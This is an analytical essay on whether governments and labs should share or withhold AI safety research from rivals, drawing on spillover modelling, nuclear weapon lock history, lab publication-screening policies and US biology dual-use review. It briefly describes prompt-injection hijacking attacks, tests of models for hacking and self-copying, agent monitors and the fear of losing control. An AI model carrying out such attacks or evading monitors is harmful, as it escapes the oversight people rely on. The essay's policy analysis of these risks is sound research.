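The benefit side of the model depends on *a*, and Chinese companies have at least promised to do much of what safety researchers recommend. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. The companies pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking them as an enemy would. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

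Since 2023, China has required companies whose public AI services could influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A recommended national standard from 2025 covers 31 categories of risk. A government that can impose a requirement on every large developer can spread a safety technique quickly, which is one of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for disclosure to do good. Zhang and colleagues caution that the current rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security, and do less to prevent catastrophes.

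Some Chinese institutions have adopted foreign safety research directly. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a framework for managing severe risks. It recommends testing models for dangerous biological knowledge with WMDP and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks that American researchers released publicly. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it has not published the results.

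WMDP came out in March 2024, 16 months before the Shanghai framework. The model assumes that the rival starts using a technique for safety on the day it arrives. If the rival instead takes a year to start, and would still have adopted the safety use on its own after two years, the safety benefit in the worked example falls from 4 to 2, and the net value falls from +1.3 to −0.7.

Tests of Chinese models give a mixed picture of what developers do in practice. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to build working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. But when tested with 31 publicly known *hijacking* attacks, which hide instructions in an email or document that the AI reads, it resisted them all.

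A plausible explanation is that customers will pay for an assistant that strangers can't hijack, but few will pay for one that refuses questions about pathogens. If so, a is highest for the safety techniques that sell, which are also those a rival would soon have developed alone. This is a guess based on one company's model, and another developer might have different priorities.

The benefit r also depends on how a rival releases its models. Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download the model and remove its refusals. Sharing a better way to train refusals would therefore do little to stop a determined criminal. It could still prevent accidents, because a user with no bad intentions has no reason to remove the refusals.

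### Whether a few months of lead matter

RAND's commentary on engaging China accepts the main premise of the counterfactual argument, that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, so withholding them may only cause a delay. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up sharply.

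In the model, faster progress raises k, the harm done for each year that the rival's capability arrives early. If Tc is half a year, sharing stops being worthwhile once k passes 8.9. Doubling k from 6 to 12 lowers the net value to −1.4, the same result as doubling Tc.

Progress had already sped up by the time RAND made this argument in January 2025. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. At the faster rate, a six-month lead amounts to 7 points instead of 3. Progress seems to have sped up again more recently. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. That gap would take seven months to close at 14 points a year, but the measured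 lag was four months. Mowshowitz similarly noted that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now", meaning that each month brings more progress.

Acceleration does not necessarily favour secrecy, though, because it can also change the other inputs. If more powerful systems also make accidents twice as harmful, r doubles along with k, and the net value in the worked example is +2.6. If AI also speeds up the rival's research, the rival will find the technique sooner. Doubling k and halving Tc leaves the net value at its original +1.3.

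RAND's reply is therefore strongest if a small lead grows into a large one that the rival can't copy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that the first country to build them gains a decisive advantage. It also cites sceptics who think espionage would make any such lead short-lived, or that a weaker state could still protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures.

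Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly to improve manufacturing, health care and other services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. That would make a runaway Chinese lead less likely, but he added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack. An official who expects a decisive advantage within a year or two would set k so high that hardly any technique with spillover could pass. Rendall and colleagues think the same race could end with both countries losing control of their systems, and an official who shares that fear would have to set r very high too.

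## What the United States shared and withheld on nuclear weapon safety

American officials faced similar decisions over devices that stop nuclear weapons from exploding by accident or without permission. They shared some of this technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and withheld some from China and Pakistan. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compares four of these decisions. He argues that a device's complexity helps determine whether a state can share it, even when both sides would benefit.

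### Locks and sensors

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, which a higher headquarters can hold. The United States developed PALs because it had placed many of its weapons with allied forces in Europe. Inspectors at bases in Germany and Turkey found aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and ready for take-off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry on guard.

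The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy such locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four possible aims:

- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
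- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably achieve the first and deter the third. The last would need a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Fitting locks to all the weapons in Europe would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

These early locks were simple. Some were electrically driven switches that needed a preset number, and others were combination locks covering the socket for a plug that armed the bomb. Engineers later placed the locks deep inside the weapon and designed them to disable it after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass them.

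An *environmental sensing device* prevents detonation until the weapon has gone through the stages of a normal flight. A missile's warhead, for example, should experience strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration. Someone who stole the warhead without the missile would have trouble reproducing that sequence.

A sensor is not enough by itself, because an accident can look like an attack. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, describe how an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. The parachute on one of them opened, much as it would have over a target. Later designs therefore used two barriers in series, called *stronglinks*. One responds to the weapon's flight, and the other responds to a signal that a person has to send deliberately. The signal is a pattern, often of 24 steps, that a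 fire or a damaged wire is extremely unlikely to produce. If each barrier fails in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one accident in a million. Designers also added *weaklinks*, which are parts that the weapon needs and that fail early in an accident. A capacitor that melts in a fuel fire, for example, disables the weapon before the heat can destroy the stronglinks.

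A state has good reason to want its enemy to have such devices. If an enemy officer fires a missile without orders, it may kill the state's own citizens. If a warhead explodes by accident, the enemy's leaders may think they are under attack and retaliate. A lock prevents some of these disasters without making the enemy's bombs more powerful.

### Ding's four cases

Ding used interviews and archival evidence to study the four decisions. The last two columns of the table describe conditions that could also explain the outcomes.

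| Recipient | Technology | Decision | Contact between weapons scientists | Political relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Shared | Little | Hostile |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld | Growing, then cut off | Wary |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld | Little | Strained by its 1998 nuclear tests |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared | Extensive | Much improved after the Cold War |

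A state can share a basic device by describing the general idea behind it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed the new American locks on nuclear weapons in a public speech in Michigan. Soviet engineers could use this information to design a lock for their own weapons without having an American one.

It is unclear whether the Soviets used the safety idea that the United States shared. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that they relied instead on "people watching people who watched still other people". A former Soviet general has implied that the Soviets had technical controls at some point. The case shows that a state can share a safety idea with an enemy, but it is weak evidence that the enemy will use it.

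A complex device is harder to share because it is part of the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood report that when American engineers wanted to add modern stronglinks to older warheads, they found little or no room for them and had to study ways of shrinking the surrounding systems. A foreign adviser helping with this would need to know a good deal about the recipient's warhead, and the advice might reveal how the adviser's own country builds its warheads. Much of the necessary skill is also *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people pass on by working together rather than through papers.

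Ding therefore argues that sharing complex devices requires close technical cooperation. Scientists have to trust each other and learn to pass on what the other side needs without giving away secrets.

He cites American cooperation with Russia as an example of this working. American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, and a formal exchange on warhead safety and security followed in 1994. The two sides agreed on security rules beforehand and mostly shared procedures and general methods rather than specific designs.

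Russia was also unusual in how much it already knew about nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the Americans and Russians worked as peers. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with about 45 for China. A careless remark about warhead design would probably have taught a Russian scientist less than a Chinese one.

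### How far politics explains the Chinese case

The main alternative explanation is that states withhold safety technology because sharing it is politically damaging or might help nuclear weapons spread. Hecker's account of the Chinese case gives this explanation considerable support.

Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who had argued for PALs in 1961, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and brought home a Chinese request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason was debatable, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States had also made the basic idea of PALs public 20 years earlier. Complexity might explain the refusal if the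 Chinese wanted an up-to-date device, but not if they wanted only basic help.

In 1994 Hecker's team concluded that Chinese weapons depended on careful handling and had few built-in safety features. The weapons apparently lacked protection against a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside went off at a single point. Chinese scientists were interested in working on weapon safety, and Hecker recommended it as one area of cooperation, but the State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of weapons and keeping track of nuclear materials. Hecker writes that most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

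Even this limited programme ended in 1999 after the Cox Report, in which a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing warhead designs. When Hecker tried to revive it in 2004, a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme. The complexity of weapon locks is unlikely to explain that outcome.

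Hecker is an interested party, since he helped start the programme and the spying allegations centred on his old laboratory. He reports a government panel's finding that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, so officials had some reason to be afraid. But the same panel wanted scientific contacts assessed separately because those contacts might help with safety.

Parts of Hecker's account support Ding. His team planned to begin with basic science and the security of nuclear materials, expecting this to build enough trust to discuss weapon safety later. The subject was complex enough to require a long period of contact, and politics ended the contact before the scientists reached weapon safety. On this reading, complexity and politics each partly explain why they never discussed it.

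Four cases are too few to show whether technical complexity or political relations matter more. The only country that received complex technology was also on fairly good terms with Washington at the time. The Soviet case is better evidence for Ding, because the United States shared the idea of the lock in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. Still, giving a speech about a lock is much easier politically than sending weapons scientists to an enemy's laboratory, so a simple device reduces the political obstacles to sharing as well as the technical ones.

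### What the laboratory visits gave away

Hecker thinks the Chinese weapons scientists were more interested in how American laboratories trained researchers, ran experiments and checked computer models against the results than in particular American secrets. That knowledge stays useful longer than any one design. In 2004 the physicist Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratories, told Hecker that only about 100 of the laboratories' 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear materials and related tasks. The laboratories were more interested in basic science, where cooperation would help them improve at less expense.

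Sharing a complex safety device through close cooperation is risky because the contact that builds trust may strengthen the rival more than the device does.

But the refusal may not have kept much from China in the long run. Hecker's team thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. China later built modern weapons laboratories without the American partnership it had wanted, and Hecker now considers them competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. The United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme. Nobody can say how much sooner China would have reached this level with American help.

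### The worry about Pakistan

After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States considered whether to help secure them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a stronger obstacle here than with China, because it recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state but not Pakistan. Pakistan also had reason to fear that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons.

American officials also worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. Outside analysts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads in pieces. Storing them this way makes an accidental nuclear explosion almost impossible, but it also makes the weapons slow to use. With better locks, Pakistani commanders might have felt safe keeping complete weapons on missiles, where a mistake in a crisis would have been more dangerous.

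The history of American weapons gives this worry some support. Early American bombs also came in two parts, and crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so there was no danger of a nuclear explosion when a bomber carrying one crashed near Albuquerque in 1950. As fear of a surprise attack grew, the United States switched to complete weapons that were ready for immediate use, and these needed better safety devices. The demand for readiness came first in that case, but PALs also made greater readiness possible. American commanders long resisted the locks, but came to accept them because they could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

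Whether withholding the locks made Pakistan safer depends on what its commanders would have done without them. If they would have kept the weapons in pieces, the refusal may have prevented a dangerous shift to assembled weapons. If fear of India would have led them to assemble the weapons anyway, the refusal only left them with worse locks.

### How well the comparison fits AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz notes several common objections to the comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology; AI is digital and hard to detect; and private companies do much of the development. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

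The most important difference for capability spillover is that a lock adds no explosive power to a weapon, while training a model to give better answers changes the model itself and may make it both safer and more capable. The lock's main military benefit is that commanders can handle their weapons more freely. The closest AI equivalent to a PAL would be a control outside the model, such as software that prevents a dangerous system from starting until two officials enter their codes. Such a control would probably have little spillover, although it might make a military more willing to use the system.

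Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology therefore cannot replace the spillover test. It helps show how difficult a transfer would be and how many secrets it might expose, but not how much the recipient would gain. RLHF, for example, would have looked as easy to share as the first PALs, because its basic idea can be stated in one sentence and exposes nothing about a weapon, yet it helped turn language models into products.

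Close contact may also matter less for AI than it did for warheads. DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced its first one, without access to OpenAI's training method. A capable AI laboratory can run thousands of experiments to work out what a paper leaves out, which Chinese warhead designers could not do with nuclear tests.

Software also spreads faster than hardware. The United States took until 1976 to fit PALs to all its tactical nuclear weapons, and in 1981 about half of those in Europe still had mechanical locks. A company can install a new monitoring program on all its servers in days, so the safety benefit can arrive almost at once, but so can any gain in capability. The recipient can copy the program for other countries, and the sharing state can't take it back.

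### Sharing the idea and building contacts early

Some methods that worked for nuclear weapons could also work for AI. The United States told the Soviet Union about the lock without handing it over. An American laboratory could similarly tell a Chinese one that it uses a monitor to check every command before an AI agent runs it, but keep the monitor's code and training data private. Withholding the details reduces spillover only if the capability gains depend on them, which was not the case with induction heads.

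Researchers can also choose a less sensitive setting for their work. In June 1998, American and Chinese scientists demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear materials at a civilian institute in Beijing, away from either side's warheads. AI researchers could demonstrate a safety test on a model that anyone can download, so that no company has to reveal its newest system. When Los Alamos tried to restart cooperation in 2004, its staff listed the benefits, risks and possible precautions for each subject separately. A government could assess AI research the same way, and approve work on testing without approving work on training.

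Both Ding's theory and Hecker's experience suggest starting such contacts well before anyone needs them. RAND likewise argues from the case of PALs that earlier engagement between experts can make later cooperation possible. These contacts can continue even when relations between governments are poor. NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that Chinese and American experts met near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, although rivalry had derailed official work on the subject. But Hecker cites a 2020 review that found similar unofficial talks on nuclear policy improved understanding but brought no lasting policy changes and did little to reduce mistrust.

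## Screening AI safety research before publication

Scientists who meet a rival's experts can choose what to tell them, but any rival can read a published paper, so a state has to apply the spillover test before publication. *Pre-publication screening* is a review to decide whether, when and in what form to release a result, and to whom.

Two AI safety organisations have written such rules for their own staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, and *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) explains why. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a London company, sorts the company's projects by how secret they should be. An *infohazard* is true information that can do harm if it spreads, and Conjecture uses the word for anything that would bring powerful AI sooner.

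The other schemes are advisory. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) gives recommendations for researchers, their managers, and the journals and conferences that publish their work. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire for people writing safety papers. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations on which safety projects to support. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) proposes a rule for one controversial field.

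| Scheme | What starts a review | What authors provide | Who decides | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (MIRI) | A wish to release a result | Usually a specific safety benefit | MIRI | Keep, share with chosen groups, publish |
| Partnership on AI | Any paper, with more scrutiny for bigger advances | Motivation, likely consequences, computing used | A separate expert panel | Publish, redact, stage, restrict, withhold |
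| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Any safety paper | A 15-question sheet | Nobody specified | None specified |
| Conjecture | The start of a project | Its scope, existing records and who knows | Project members, a coordinator and outside advisers | Secret, private, public |
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Signs that work could advance capabilities | Nothing formal | The researchers | Publish widely, or show a few trusted people first |
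| Guest and colleagues | A request for support | An explanation of how the project reduces risk | The funder, with outside experts | Support or refuse, share findings selectively |

### From first idea to release

Suppose a laboratory has built a better monitor for AI agents and wants to publish the design, code and training data. Reviewers could approve everything, delay publication for six months, remove the training data, give the code only to vetted researchers, or keep the project secret. Partnership on AI recommends a separate panel for this decision, arguing that it requires different expertise from ordinary peer review, which judges whether the work is sound.

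Conjecture sets a project's level of secrecy before the work begins. The project's leader agrees on it with a coordinator, who in 2022 was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as a secret. Anyone can ask for secrecy, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal.

Reviewing a project early can stop a secret from spreading, but the reviewers have no results to judge. By the time they can review a finished paper, dozens of people may know the results. Conjecture calculated how quickly secrecy fails as more people learn a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%. Each secret project at Conjecture therefore has a written list of the people who know about it and of any facts they may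 discuss more widely.

Conjecture's policy allows a project to be published only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. The company was considering Christiano, among others, as one of these outsiders. Staff can propose a new disclosure level for a project at any time, and the company planned to review the whole policy every quarter.

These rules favour waiting because a laboratory can publish a withheld result later but can't take it back once it is out. Soares makes a similar argument for MIRI, adding that it can take a long time to see where an insight leads. He accepts that waiting has drawbacks. Other researchers have less time to build on a late result, and someone else may spend months rediscovering it.

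### What authors are asked about spillover

Six of the 15 questions in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet concern spillover. Researchers filling it in explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, then name a way it could speed up capabilities. They tick one box if the work advances a task that capability researchers already study, and another if it advances any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". The last two questions cover skills that go with general intelligence in people, and safety gains that depend on capability gains.

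RLHF would have met the sheet's criterion for general goals, but Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the list of those goals after InstructGPT came out. The induction-head research would probably have passed, because it improved no model. Even if the researchers had guessed that it would inspire new architectures, the sheet has no rule for turning such a guess into a decision.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled in sample sheets, some for their own papers. One of those papers introduced text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. On its sheet, they admitted modifying a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text faster, which helps capability research. They left the efficiency box unticked because other tools already gave similar speedups. This argument is reasonable because it considers what the change added to existing tools, but an author who only wanted approval would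 also make it.

Partnership on AI warns reviewers not to rely only on the authors' account, because authors who expect that disclosing risks will prevent publication may leave out the worst ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that critics challenge each applicant's explanation and that funders consult outside experts. They also report that reviewers of their paper sometimes disagreed with its examples of projects that reduce risk much more than they increase usefulness.

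Conjecture's policy describes spillover more narrowly. All five of its examples of infohazards involve training networks faster. One is revealing to outsiders that Conjecture is interested in a published speedup, since that could draw attention to the speedup. None covers a technique that makes a model easier to sell, which is how RLHF had its largest effect.

### Which schemes are still in use

MIRI's rule now applies to much less research. In December 2020 the institute announced that its undisclosed research programme had largely failed. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* then set out a shift towards policy and public outreach. Conjecture's 2022 policy is still on its website, but that doesn't show whether the staff still follow it. The remaining schemes were never binding.

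Conferences have some power to make authors comply. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and it introduced a checklist for 2021. According to Partnership on AI, the checklist covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. An author could complete it carefully without estimating how much a safety technique would help a competitor.

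Interpretability researchers have mostly continued to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. They include Neel Nanda, Stephen Casper and Lucius Bushnaq, who all took part in the 2023 debate about whether such work should be public. A list of open problems reveals less than a solution to one, so their participation doesn't show that any of them had changed his mind.

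### The 2023 debate over interpretability

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers publish most interpretability work but first show any work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a small, trusted group. They collected opinions from colleagues, and others replied in the comments.

One commenter favored publishing because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a paper helps interpretability proportionally much more. Another argued that interpretability will advance through software that thousands of people use, complain about and fix. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone were able to look inside their models five years later and did so.

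James Payor, a commenter on the other side, admired the line of research that produced induction heads but thought publishing it was harmful. He pointed to Hyena, an architecture built by Poli and colleagues, who wrote that part of their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues note this statement but doubt that accidental insights are a major effect of safety research, because so many people are already trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

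Bushnaq's argument poses the most difficult problem for screening. He expects an interpretability tool's value for safety to rise roughly in proportion to its value for capabilities. He thinks tools too weak to help anyone build a better model are also too weak to make one safe. If he is right, reviewers will approve a long series of harmless papers and then face a hard choice over the first one that matters. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly warn that five minor publications without bad effects are weak evidence about the effects of a major one.

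The participants drew different practical conclusions. Bushnaq wanted non-disclosure agreements, or at least promises of secrecy, in place before anyone made a breakthrough. Soares preferred a large community that shared everything internally and promised not to use it for capabilities. Casper thought that if work is too risky to publish, researchers should often avoid doing it. Nanda also cared more about which projects people choose, and worried that newcomers were paralysing themselves over first projects that were very unlikely to advance capabilities.

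### Commercial secrecy at the leading laboratories

The largest laboratories also have commercial reasons to withhold research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff told the newspaper that the company was most reluctant to release results that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad.

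Anthropic has said that it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it has a formal procedure for difficult cases. But it has published much less of that procedure than Conjecture has of its own. OpenAI has published its pretraining loss figures but not the training method behind its first reasoning models.

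Partnership on AI observes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or to protect valuable technology. The company's other behaviour may offer clues. If the danger is real, the company should be willing to show the result privately to a government testing body, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. A company that withholds a paper because its own model did badly on a safety test cannot plausibly cite spillover or misuse as the reason.

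An embargo imposed for commercial reasons also keeps a technique from rival states. Such embargoes tend to cover commercially valuable techniques, which often have large capability spillover. But a company has no commercial reason to exempt a result that would prevent accidents elsewhere, and it has a strong incentive to publish a harmful result that improves its reputation.

Publications bring academics jobs and grants, so a panel of professors may be too lenient. A panel of company executives, who have the opposite incentive, may be too strict. A mixed panel would help only if neither group could overrule the other and members from competing companies could not exploit the work they reviewed.

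### How long to delay

A delay can be better than either immediate release or permanent secrecy. In the earlier worked example, sharing a technique was worth +1.3 to the sharing state. The rival would have found the capability use in six months and the safety use in two years. If the state waits d years, both of those periods shrink by d, so for delays of up to six months

V = 0.5 × 4 × (2 − d) − 0.9 × 6 × (0.5 − d)

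At d = 0.5, the rival already has the capability use, so the second term is zero and V rises to +3. Any further delay only reduces the safety benefit. If the rival would have needed a year to reach the capability use, V is −1.4 for immediate sharing, +0.3 after a six-month delay, and +2 after a year's delay.

The inputs are invented, but the reasoning is general. When a rival would soon find the profitable use and neglect the protective one, the sharing state does best to release the technique at about the time the rival catches up. The calculation leaves out the state's own developers and those of its allies, who would also have to wait. A government could avoid making them wait by giving them the technique privately. Guest and colleagues similarly suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with people working on safeguards, possibly through a national AI safety institute. They concede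 that this would often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific openness and makes findings harder to check.

### One lenient laboratory decides for all

When several laboratories have the same result, any one of them can release it. The decision therefore falls to the laboratory that is most optimistic about publishing, which is also the one most likely to be wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse*.

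Suppose five laboratories find a technique whose publication would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

With 20 laboratories, the chance of a bad release would be 88%. If the five laboratories voted instead and followed the majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would fall to 0.9%.

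Conjecture's requirement that everyone on a project agree goes further and creates the reverse problem. If publishing a technique would do good, and each of five people has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Conjecture chose to lean towards secrecy because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. A government that wanted rivals to have safer systems would have less reason to accept so many wrongly blocked publications.

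The figures also hold only if people make their mistakes independently. AI safety researchers read the same papers and forums, and many have worked at the same few companies. If they had all underestimated RLHF for the same reason, a vote among them would not have helped.

### The price of withholding safety work

Withholding a safety technique can lead to accidents at other developers that it would have prevented. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance a year of a serious accident that a new monitor would prevent. Delaying the monitor's publication by six months would cause 0.25 accidents on average (10 × 0.05 × 0.5). Some of those developers may be in the rival state, but most of the damage could fall on the sharing state's own companies and allies.

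Secret work also gets less scrutiny. Google DeepMind had reported its scores on reading-comprehension questions as a safety result, so Ren and colleagues could object to that use. A laboratory that keeps its safety tests private may use a bad one for years, leaving the people who rely on it less safe than they believe.

Soares listed several other drawbacks for MIRI: fewer chances to try out new researchers, less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and donors who could not see what they were funding. He thought MIRI would probably experience most of these in full. MIRI accepted them partly because researchers said they thought more freely in private. Many had been avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet considered, and privacy let them explore an idea first and worry about its effects later. The evidence for this benefit comes from the staff's own reports, and the programme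 did not succeed. Because outsiders never saw the details, they can learn little about which approaches to avoid.

Duplication is harder to see because nobody announces it. If five companies each spend a year developing the same test for dangerous behaviour, four of those years could have gone to other safety problems. Companies with small safety teams will notice the loss most.

Even a good review panel would withhold many harmless results. Take the earlier example of 500 safety techniques, ten of which have large spillovers, and suppose a panel catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag eight dangerous techniques and 49 harmless ones, so only 14% of the techniques it withholds would be dangerous. This may be acceptable if flagged work is only delayed briefly, but it is much harder to defend if the panel's only alternative to publication is permanent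 secrecy.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often screening has changed a decision about AI safety research. In one known review, MIRI checked whether *logical induction*, its method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, could be dangerous, and then released it. An organisation could publish the number of results it reviewed, delayed or altered without revealing their contents. It could also record how often a later review reversed the first. Without such figures, nobody can say whether screening stopped any spillover or only slowed safety research.

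### Asking about a particular rival

Almost all these schemes screen results by their overall effect on the world. Conjecture considers the effect on when powerful AI arrives, and Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the effect on general capabilities. Both tests would rule out a paper that sped up everyone's AI development equally but could allow one that only helped a rival catch up.

Rules for international research have the opposite weakness. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance for academics that covers a foreign collaborator's possible military links, the political environment in the collaborator's country, and whether others could misuse the research. It does not cover capability spillover. A state applying the spillover test would need to combine both kinds of review. For the new monitor, the state's reviewers would ask whether the rival already has something similar, how soon it would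 build one, and whether it has enough computing power to benefit.

They would also need to ask how safe the rival's systems would be after the research was shared. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but still too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose releasing a system earns a developer 10 units, and in an accident the developer would lose 50 and other people 450. At a 30% chance of an accident, the developer expects to lose 5 and does not release the system. If a shared safety technique cuts the chance to 10%, the developer expects to gain 5 and releases the system, while everyone else expects to lose 45. The release does more good than harm overall only if the chance falls below 2%. If many of the people at risk live in the sharing state, that state could be worse off sharing a moderately effective technique than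 sharing nothing.

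## How biology reviews dual-use research

Biologists had to decide what to do with dangerous results long before AI researchers did. In 2004 a committee of the American National Research Council recommended ways to review "experiments of concern", and the US government has since built a formal system for reviewing *dual-use research of concern*, meaning life science work whose results someone could foreseeably misuse to threaten public health or national security. The rules bind any scientist or institution that takes federal money for life science research, whereas most AI screening schemes are voluntary.

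### Four levels of review

Until 2026 the American rules relied on lists. The first government-wide policy, from March 2012, listed 15 dangerous agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful. A project needed a full review only if it combined a listed agent with a listed kind of experiment. The first half of that check is easy, because scientists know which agent they are working with.

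The current rules, in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), drop the list of agents and concentrate on what an experiment could produce. They name seven outcomes:

- a more harmful agent
- an agent that defeats immunity or a vaccine
- an agent that resists treatment or escapes detection
- an agent that survives longer or spreads more easily
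- an agent that infects new hosts or tissues
- people, animals or plants that are more susceptible to an agent
- an extinct or eradicated agent brought back

The government will not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might lead to one of them goes through four levels of review.

1. The lead researcher judges whether the project could produce any of the outcomes and signs a statement.
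2. A committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five expert members who have no conflict of interest, helps to analyse the risks and benefits. Another official certifies the application under penalty of law.
3. The funding agency checks the statements and looks for risky projects that the researchers did not identify.
4. A single federal board reviews the risky proposals that an agency is considering and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.

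Under the policy, research "might" produce an outcome if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it. This excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Two careful reviewers could still disagree about whether a project with, say, a 2% chance of producing a more transmissible virus meets this standard.

Review continues after the grant. A researcher whose experiment may have crossed the line must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can cost the researcher and the institution their funding and bar them from new federal life science money for up to five years. The rules for publication are much weaker, since journals "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review but don't have to.

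### The bird flu papers of 2011

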